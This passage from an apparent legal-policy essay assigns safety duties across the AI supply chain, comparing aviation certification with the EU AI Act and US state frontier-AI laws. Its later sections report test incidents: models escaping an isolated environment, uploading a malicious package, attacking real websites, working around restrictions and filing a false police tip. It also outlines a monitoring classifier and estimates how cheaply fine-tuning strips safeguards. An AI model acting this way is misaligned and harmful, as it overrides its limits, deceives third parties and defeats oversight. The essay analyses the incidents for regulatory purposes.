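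Lion Air was also at fault. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and they could not confirm that the airline's engineers had tested it properly after fitting it. An airline can reasonably have a duty to test a sensor, but Lion Air could not train its pilots to deal with MCAS when Boeing had not told them about it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not have the full facts either. In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had given misleading information about MCAS to the FAA staff responsible for training requirements.

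EASA recognises in its guidance that a design can meet every requirement and still be unsafe, because its approval rests on assumptions, including some about what crews will do. When a crew makes a mistake, EASA recommends checking whether crews understand the system "and its logic" after standard training, which helps avoid blaming the crew by default. The remedy may be a design change, better training or telling operators about a particular feature.

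But disclosure did not solve the problem, because only Boeing could correct the design. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a false sensor reading to the flight manual, and Boeing told them about MCAS. An FAA analysis the next month estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the tail motor but were flying too fast to move the tail back by hand.

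China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft on 11 March, the EU followed on 12 March, and the United States, the state of design, acted on 13 March. Other countries could act before the FAA did because they had the power to ground aircraft on their own registers and close their airspace to foreign ones. Soon all 387 aircraft, at 59 airlines, were out of service. The authorities could reach every aircraft because each one had a registration number, a known operator and a certificate, and none could carry passengers without using an airport.

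The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, and EASA did so in January 2021. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, but each airline still had to install the new software and retrain its pilots.

### Supplemental type certificates

Companies other than the manufacturer often modify aircraft, for example by turning a passenger aircraft into a freighter. A company that makes such a major change needs a supplemental type certificate. According to EASA, the company must show that both the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements. For a new cargo door, this includes the surrounding fuselage as well as the door.

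The company then has a certificate holder's duties for the change, so it must collect reports about the door, investigate faults and propose corrections. The original manufacturer remains responsible for its own design. If the company relies on the manufacturer's certification data under an agreement, the manufacturer must confirm that it has no technical objection and agree to cooperate on later problems. Without such an agreement, the company must produce the evidence itself.

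The supplemental certificate applies only to the configurations that the company has shown to be safe. It does not automatically cover a later version of the aircraft, even if the door would fit. The company's obligations also depend on the change. Fitting a different engine to a large aeroplane requires an approved design organisation, but a lighter procedure may be enough for a new seating layout. Part 21 does not require the company to run a reporting system for minor changes.

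### Orphan aircraft

Aircraft become orphans if the holder of their type certificate ceases to exist, gives up the certificate or stops meeting its obligations. EASA's preferred solution, according to its internal work instruction *Transfer, surrender, limitation, suspension and revocation of a product related certificate* (2025), is to transfer the certificate to another capable company. If nobody takes it over, the aircraft lose their certificates of airworthiness once the type certificate is invalid.

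EASA's *Specific Airworthiness Specifications* says the agency could once approve an orphan aircraft's design itself, which let the aircraft keep flying with a restricted certificate. A 2018 change in EU law ended new approvals of this kind. An EASA answer from January 2024 says that future orphans may not operate at all, but the 2025 instruction allows an exceptional permit for non-commercial flights, mainly in simple aircraft.

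The rules are less strict when only a modification is an orphan. If the company that designed the cargo door goes bankrupt, aircraft that already have the door can keep flying, but nobody may install another. EASA still watches for faults. If a dangerous one appears and no company can design a repair, the agency's only option may be to order airlines to remove the door.

The United States also tries to help others maintain orphan designs. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code allows the FAA, under certain conditions, to release engineering data without the owner's consent when a certificate has been inactive for at least three years. The FAA first looks for the owner or the owner's heirs, as its *Request for Information on Current Type Certificate (TC) Holders* describes. In March 2026, the FAA's *Notice of Intent To Designate as Abandoned Century Flight Systems, Inc* proposed to designate 765 of the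 company's supplemental certificates as abandoned so that the agency could release their data.

### A certificate holder for an AI model

In the running example, the developer in A would be the type certificate holder. It would have to collect reports about its model, investigate them and offer corrections for as long as people used the model. The firm in B would hold a supplemental certificate for the medical version, and the hospital group in D would be the airline. Suppose the hospital discovers that the model drops details from long documents. What each party could do depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight:

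| Party | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer as certificate holder | Correct or withdraw the model for every customer at once | Publish a warning and a corrected version, but not replace copies that others hold |
| Fine-tuner as supplemental certificate holder | Retest and retrain its version through the developer's service; depend on the developer to correct the original | Retrain and replace its own version, but not copies it has passed on |
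| Deployer as airline | Report the flaw, add checks or stop; usually not correct the model itself | Report the flaw, add checks or stop; also install a correction or retrain its copy |

The developer of a hosted model could be a better certificate holder than an aircraft manufacturer. It can correct the model without waiting for hundreds of customers to install a new part, and the requests it receives may reveal flaws before anyone reports them. But a correction could change the summaries in ways the hospital has not tested. The hospital would be responsible for checking a system that had changed without its knowledge, much like an airline whose pilots had never heard of MCAS. The developer should therefore have to tell deployers about significant changes as well as known flaws, and give them time to test a change unless it is urgent.

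For an open-weight model, the developer could still investigate reports and publish a correction, but it could not send the correction to everyone who needs it. Part 21 only requires a manufacturer to contact the operators it knows about, but aviation authorities can find the others through their registers. Authorities could create a similar register of hospitals and other high-risk deployers, listing the model and version each one uses. A health regulator in D could then order every hospital with the faulty version to correct it or stop using it. The person in E would not register, so the register would do nothing to prevent the break-ins.

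The supplemental certificate is harder to adapt. Engineers can usually work out which parts of a fuselage a new door affects, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the new training. The firm in B would have to test much more than its summaries, which could be expensive for a small firm. EU law avoids some of this cost by giving fine-tuners a provider's duties only above a threshold amount of training, though that amount may be a poor guide to how dangerous the change is.

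Fixing the original model would not automatically fix the medical version. The firm in B would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights or find another fix, and then test the result. Under the aviation rule, its old approval would not cover the new combination.

AI deployers differ in size, as aircraft operators do. According to EASA, a licensed airline must normally manage its own aircraft's airworthiness, but some smaller commercial operators can hire an approved organisation to do it, and private owners of simple aircraft may do it themselves. Similarly, a large hospital group could have its own staff track warnings and test new versions, while a village surgery could hire an approved firm. This would work only if such firms exist and the developer gives them the information they need.

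A developer might object that a duty for the life of the model is too expensive. An aircraft manufacturer can earn money from spare parts for decades, but a developer that gives away a model's weights may earn nothing from a hospital that still uses them five years later. Some developers would probably publish fewer models if they had such a duty.

The rules on orphan aircraft suggest a compromise. A developer could end its support after giving notice, and hospitals would have to stop using the model unless another capable organisation took over. If only the firm in B disappeared, hospitals could perhaps keep the medical version until somebody found a serious fault, but no other hospital could adopt it. The authorities could release the developer's test results and training records to anyone willing to maintain the model, as with abandoned aircraft certificates in the United States. They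 would have to collect these while the developer still existed.

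## Whom do AI laws in force make responsible?

The European Union's AI Act divides duties among several parties but places most of them on whoever develops and markets a model or system. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties only on developers of the most advanced models. California's law already applies, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Roles in the EU's AI Act

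The AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes between models and systems. A model needs other software, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act gives providers of general-purpose models different duties from the parties that supply or use systems. Its strictest rules for systems cover those it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first.

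| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| Provider of a system | Whoever does the same for a system | If it is high-risk: manage the risks, write instructions, complete a conformity assessment, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents |
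| Importer | A party in the EU that places on the market a system bearing a non-EU company's name | Check that the provider has done the assessment and paperwork |
| Distributor | Any other party in the supply chain that makes a system available in the EU | Check the CE mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions |
| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs and report risks |

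The duties of the last three roles apply mainly to high-risk systems. Importers and distributors are like carriers of dangerous goods, since they check the paperwork and not the contents. The AI Act uses "operator" for all the parties that handle systems, whereas a Seveso site has only one operator.

According to the European Commission, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

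If country D in the running example is in the EU, the developer in A is the provider of a model, the firm in B is the provider of a system for summarising patient records, and the hospital group is the deployer. The platform in C is probably a distributor if it offers the complete summary tool. If it only stores the weights, neither "importer" nor "distributor" seems to fit, because the Act defines both in terms of systems.

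### How a deployer becomes a provider

A hospital that changes an AI system can take on the duties of the company that built it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can still allocate the duties differently.
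- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose the hospital group buys a chatbot for drafting letters, and its staff start using it to decide which emergency patients to see first. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital group becomes the provider. It would need technical documentation, a risk management system and a conformity assessment for a product it did not build.

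The chatbot company is then no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still give the hospital information, technical access and other reasonable help. But this duty does not apply, and the company need not hand over its documentation, if it clearly specified, even in a single sentence of its terms, that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system.

The rule seems fair to a company that never meant its chatbot for medicine. But it gives the hospital a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to perform them, so the hospital would probably have to stop using the chatbot for triage. That may well be the best result for patients, as long as the hospital's managers know about the rule before staff start using the chatbot this way.

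In aviation, the original manufacturer remains responsible for its own design after another company modifies the aircraft. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, the new provider replaces the original one, although a developer that supplied the underlying model keeps its separate duties as a model provider.

### What information must pass down the chain

The provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to firms that build systems on it, without waiting for them to ask. The Commission lists what this includes:

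- the model's intended tasks and the acceptable use policy;
- its architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output;
- instructions for integrating it, and the infrastructure and tools this requires;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider selected the data.

The provider must keep this up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. Some open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

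The firm that builds a high-risk system, called the provider, must give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how people should oversee it. Article 25 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs from them. A deployer that finds a risk must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

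In the running example, the developer in A must give documentation to the firm in B, which must give instructions to the hospital. The developer has no direct duty to the hospital. If the developer knows that its model drops details from long documents, the doctors will learn this only if the firm tells the hospital.

The Commission's list also doesn't specifically mention test results. The firm could still argue that it is entitled to know about the dropped details, because the documentation must help it understand the model's limitations. An explicit duty to disclose known faults would be more useful, since a developer can fully describe a model's architecture without mentioning that the model's summaries are unreliable.

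### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

Article 25 of the AI Act covers changes to systems, but no equivalent article covers changes to models. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* points out that, under the Act's introductory text, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the text does not specify when the fine-tuner becomes its provider.

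The Commission tried to settle this in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a fine-tuner would be unwise to ignore them.

A fine-tuner becomes the provider of a modified model if it makes a "significant change" to the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains that this is a case-by-case judgment, with a general presumption that a change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In symbols, the presumption applies if

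*C*(modification) > *C*(original) / 3.

Suppose the developer in A used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model. The line is then

(6 × 10²⁵) / 3 = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the firm in B uses 10²² FLOP to produce its medical version, it falls short by a factor of 2,000.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the two amounts:

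- For a model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. (10²³ FLOP is the amount above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose.)

The firm in B would still be well below the line, because the original is a model with systemic risk. But the fallback line is one-sixth of the line based on the true figure, so a fine-tuner doing a much larger job would have good reason to ask the developer how much compute was used to train the original model.

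A fine-tuner that meets the one-third test has limited duties. The Commission expects it to document its changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the test applies only to downstream parties. If the developer in A fine-tunes its own model, the result is legally still the same model, and the developer remains responsible for it.

### Is one third the right line?

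The objection to the one-third line is that a very small fine-tune can remove a model's safeguards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the person in E trains a model with a trillion parameters on a million tokens of examples in which it helps with break-ins. This uses about

6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ is more than three million times higher. A company could use far more compute to teach the model Danish law without making it any more dangerous.

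The usual reply is that a low threshold would burden thousands of harmless modifiers. A threshold low enough to include the fine-tune in E could also include a clinic that teaches a model the format of its letters. Each of these modifiers would have to write documentation, and the Commission would have to find the few dangerous models among the rest. The Commission chose a high threshold so that most firms could adapt models without becoming providers.

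This is a good reply to anyone who wants a lower compute line, but it does not show that compute is the right measure. A compute line also gives some odd results for the largest models. A fine-tune of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall below the line for the developer's model, even though a new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to have systemic risk. If three firms in turn each added 10²⁵ FLOP, they would together add half as much compute as the original training without any of them crossing the line. The chemical park with five companies had the same problem.

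The Commission's basic test is whether a change is significant, so it could decide that removing safeguards from a very capable model is a significant change, however little compute it takes. Saying so in the guidelines would help.

Even then, we shouldn't expect too much from the change. The person in E would ignore a duty to write documentation. The firm in B would comply, but documentation alone would not show the firm that its training had accidentally weakened the model's refusals. Requiring a short set of safety tests after each fine-tune would be more useful, at least for models offered to other people, and would cost a small firm much less than a provider's full duties.

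### What applies now

Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Research before a model reaches the market is partly exempt.

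The rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25, do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed most of them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the postponed rules will start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as triage and recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

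The Commission can therefore act against the developer in A now, but the Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind the firm in B or the hospital. If the summary tool counts as a medical device and is high-risk for that reason, those duties will probably start in August 2028. Until then, medical device law would apply to the firm.

### Frontier developers in three American states

The three state laws apply to a "frontier developer". *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines this as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

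New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

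The state threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer in A used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would have the EU's stricter duties but fall outside all three state laws.

In California and New York, the definition includes someone who "intends to use" enough compute, so a company can become a duty holder as soon as it starts training. British major-hazard law similarly covers anyone who proposes to run a plant.

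Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and deals with them, and must follow it. It sends the state a summary of its assessments of risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another schedule.

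The laws differ in some of the details:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register their names, addresses and owners | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
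| Large developers need an annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |

All three states set a 24-hour deadline for telling an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Registration in New York and Illinois resembles the notification that operators must give under the Seveso Directive.

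The duty itself is much weaker than under Seveso. A chemical plant's operator must take all necessary measures to prevent a major accident, while a large frontier developer must mainly publish its own plan and follow it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state laws do not guarantee adequate plans. Audits in Illinois will help establish whether developers follow their plans, but a developer could pass by following an unambitious one.

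New York nearly had a stronger rule. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments removed this prohibition and a requirement for annual audits.

### How the states count fine-tuning

In all three states, the compute counted for a frontier model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore cannot stay below 10²⁶ by stopping the first run early and calling the rest of the training something else.

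The rule is harder to apply when different companies do the original training and the fine-tuning. Suppose a firm adds 5 × 10²⁵ operations to the model from A. The total is

6 × 10²⁵ + 5 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶,

which makes the result a frontier model. California and New York define a frontier developer by how much compute "the person" has used or intends to use. Neither company used 10²⁶ on its own, so on a narrow reading there would be a frontier model without a frontier developer.

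The narrow reading, which leaves the original training out of the fine-tuner's total, seems better even though it leaves a gap. If the original training counted, a hospital that used 10²² operations to adapt a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be a frontier developer, and it is hard to believe that any legislature intended this. The law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

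The table compares the narrow reading with the EU's guidelines:

| Original training (FLOP) | Added by another firm (FLOP) | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 10²² | Not presumed to be a provider | Not a frontier model |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | Presumed provider of the modified model | Not a frontier model |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumed provider of the modified model | A frontier model, but probably no frontier developer |
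| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Presumed provider of the modified model | The firm is a frontier developer |

In Illinois, the *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, provided that the original developer would not be the frontier developer of a version made by an unaffiliated party. The party that made the new version would be its frontier developer if it met the definition for that version. The enacted law omits this clause, which would have protected the original developer from answering for versions it had never seen but would not have settled how to count the compute.

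New York's original law also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. According to Cooley, the amendments dropped this coverage. A company can therefore transfer some of a frontier model's abilities to a smaller model without becoming a frontier developer.

### What deployers owe under the state laws

Deployers owe nothing under the three state laws unless they also train frontier models. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. In the running example, this excludes the firm in B, the platform in C and the hospital group in D. (The state laws do use the word "deploy", but for a developer that makes its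 model available to others.)

The laws also cover only very large harms. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
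- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose the developer in A had used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The missing penicillin allergy would fall outside the definition, because it affects one patient and is not one of these kinds of incident. The break-ins would probably fall outside it too if the person in E directed the model closely, or if the damage was less than $1 billion. The state laws could require the developer to plan for a much worse cyberattack, and some of the precautions it took might also make ordinary break-ins harder. But the laws do not require anyone to check the medical summaries.

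This narrow scope suits a state agency with a small staff, which can watch a few large companies more easily than every hospital. The hospital still has its duties under other laws, but the AI laws do not help it get information from the developer beyond the short public report.

### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt, or override, the state laws. The White House urged it to do so in March 2026, according to Cooley. An executive order also directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The order does not itself repeal any state law, so developers have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

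Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that Congress was still considering several bills in August 2026. The group also said that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, developers face a federal restriction that may be much stronger than the state laws, but they cannot find out in advance how to satisfy it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed. A developer that met it would not have to satisfy an equivalent or weaker state requirement separately. The proposal would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. The government would set the safety standards and check that developers meet them, which would be a big improvement on letting each developer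 write its own. But these duties would also fall only on developers, so the firm in B and the hospital would have no more duties than they do under the state laws.

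## Who holds the duty while the developer still runs the model?

While a model's weights stay with the developer, the developer can watch how customers use the model and can change it or switch it off. This makes the developer the obvious duty holder for the model itself. But the customer decides which systems the model can reach and whether anyone checks its work.

In the running example, suppose the developer in A has not yet published the weights. The hospital group in D uses the model through the API as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. The agent reads patients' records, drafts prescriptions and sends them to the pharmacy.

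### What the developer can do

| Power | What it allows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Check customers | Refuse an account or close one | Customers can lie about who they are and what they want |
| Monitor use | Search all customers' requests for misuse and faults | Each request may look harmless, and reading them intrudes on privacy |
| Refuse | Train the model to decline some requests and filter out others | The model cannot tell whether the person asking is really a doctor |
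| Patch | Correct the model for every customer at once | The correction may break something a customer relied on |
| Suspend | Stop one customer's use, or everyone's | A general suspension also stops harmless uses |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used some of these powers in 2026 when it revoked a global telecom company's access to its Mythos model, according to a source in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House had said that an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. Anthropic could end the access easily, but the customer had already used the model.

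On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports that the company suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. A hospital that relied on either model would have lost access to it, so deployers should have a way to keep working without the model.

### What only the deployer controls

When the hospital's agent asks to send a prescription, the developer can see the request but not whether the prescription will go to a real pharmacy or a test system, whether a doctor approves it first, or who the patient is if the hospital has removed the name. The hospital decides all of this.

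Reed and colleagues point out that an agent's user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. The hospital therefore can't predict every step, but it can restrict what the agent is able to do. If the agent can draft prescriptions but not send them, a doctor has to act before any prescription reaches the pharmacy. Reed and colleagues warn that people who review an AI's work this way may start to approve whatever it recommends. The hospital could check for this by occasionally inserting a draft with a known error and seeing whether the doctor catches it.

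A developer's own tests are a poor substitute for tests in the deployer's setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine. After Anthropic improved the system, it did much better in the company's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where new users found it easy to manipulate, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

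Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what the EU AI Act's model providers, system providers and deployers each know, and that making providers disclose more does not solve the problem. They also note that many agents do not count as high-risk, so most of the Act's duties for systems would not apply to them. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office split enforcement, which could slow the response when an agent fails.

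Reed and colleagues would hold the organisation that uses the agent, here the hospital, mainly responsible. Others in the chain would share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Holding the hospital mainly responsible seems right for permissions and human review. But the developer of a hosted model can see the same fault at hundreds of hospitals and correct it for all of them, so by these criteria it should bear more responsibility than the developer of a published model.

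### Resellers and customers who fine-tune

Large cloud companies also sell access to models that other firms developed. If the hospital buys access this way, the cloud company knows the customer's name and payment details. The developer may see only anonymous traffic, or none at all if the cloud company runs the model itself. Each company might assume that the other is watching for break-ins.

Whoever opens the account can best check the customer. If a reseller opens it, the developer should still be able to require those checks and cut off the reseller for neglecting them. Their contract should also state who monitors requests, who can suspend a customer and how quickly each must warn the other.

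When customers fine-tune a model through the developer's API, they supply the examples, but the developer runs the training and keeps the new weights. The developer can inspect the examples and test or delete the modified model. In the EU, such a customer would rarely use enough computing power to become the modified model's provider.

The developer should therefore rerun its refusal tests after each fine-tune, since it already has them and the customer may not. The customer should test for faults in its own task, such as missing allergies.

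### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

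Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search raised the count to four, all in tests built by the same partner. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

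The faulty connection does not fully explain what the models did. In a follow-up study, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That may be true, but whoever sets up a test evidently cannot count on the model to detect that the targets are real.

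Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. A hospital that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 2% chance of seeing a fault that rare. A duty to look for such faults therefore has to fall mainly on the developer, which has enough records to find them.

The partner built the tests, but Anthropic commissioned them and supplied models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Under a rule like the one in British construction law, Anthropic would be the client. It would have to confirm that the environment was closed, or appoint somebody to do so.

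The answer may differ when an outside body runs its own test. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test the Institute ran. Because the Institute controlled that test, it was better placed than Anthropic to contain the model.

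### The false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

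In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the company had told the model not to log in, buy anything, give out personal details or send anything harmful, but had not told it to avoid filling in forms.

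According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company took 72 days to discover what had happened and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That is a fair description of the outcome, because the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. But the spam filter belonged to the police, and Anthropic's own precautions had failed.

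Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that watches a test as it runs. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier would help with a test like the partner's, but it might well have missed the police tip, because Anthropic had given Haiku internet access on purpose.

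A reporting deadline would not have helped much either. Aviation's 72-hour limit, for example, starts only when somebody identifies the defect, and most of the delay in Philadelphia came before that. A developer that lets a model act on live websites should have a duty to check promptly what the model did. It should also use technical means to block forms and payments that the test does not need, since instructions to the model may leave something out.

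### Who was the duty holder before release?

When a model is used only internally, the developer is also the host, the deployer and the user, so it is easy to identify who holds the duty. A Seveso operator has duties before its plant opens, and a developer could similarly have duties before it has a customer. The harder problem is that outsiders may not know there is anything to inspect.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often use versions of their models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers get. Staff may let a model change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. They can also alter it continuously, without the numbered releases that would prompt a new assessment. Internal models don't attract the complaints and outside research that public products do. At nuclear plants, by contrast, American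 inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data.

In California, the large frontier developer holds the duty and must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use to the state. Kwon and Casper object that the law does not define "extensively", one of its key terms for internal use, and that nobody independently verifies the summaries. A false police tip would also be far too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

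### Does the EU's research exemption cover these tests?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) say the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. On this view, the EU rules gave neither company a duty to contain those tests. There is also a practical case for the exemption, because a developer must be able to study a dangerous model before it knows whether the model is safe to sell.

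The opposing reading is based on the fact that a company can put a system into service for its own use. Once staff rely on a model for ordinary work, it is hard to call everything they do with it testing before use. Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems developed and put into service for scientific research, but only if that is their "sole purpose". A model that also writes the company's software seems to fall outside this exemption. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is out of scope.

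Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines both sides and treats the question as open. He also considers whether the Act can apply when people in the EU use a system's output, wherever the company is.

Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they meant their cybersecurity tests to be simulations, and the Act defines real-world testing quite narrowly. Anthropic could not say the same of the police tip, because it deliberately sent the model to live websites. Haiku 4.5 was also already on sale, so the exemption for work before release seems a poor fit.

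The opposing reading is stronger for a model that staff already use than for one that exists only in a test. But a preventive duty should not depend on this distinction, because Hugging Face suffered the same break-in either way. The EU could keep the exemption for most research and still require developers to contain any test that might reach outside systems.

### The Commission's planned investigations

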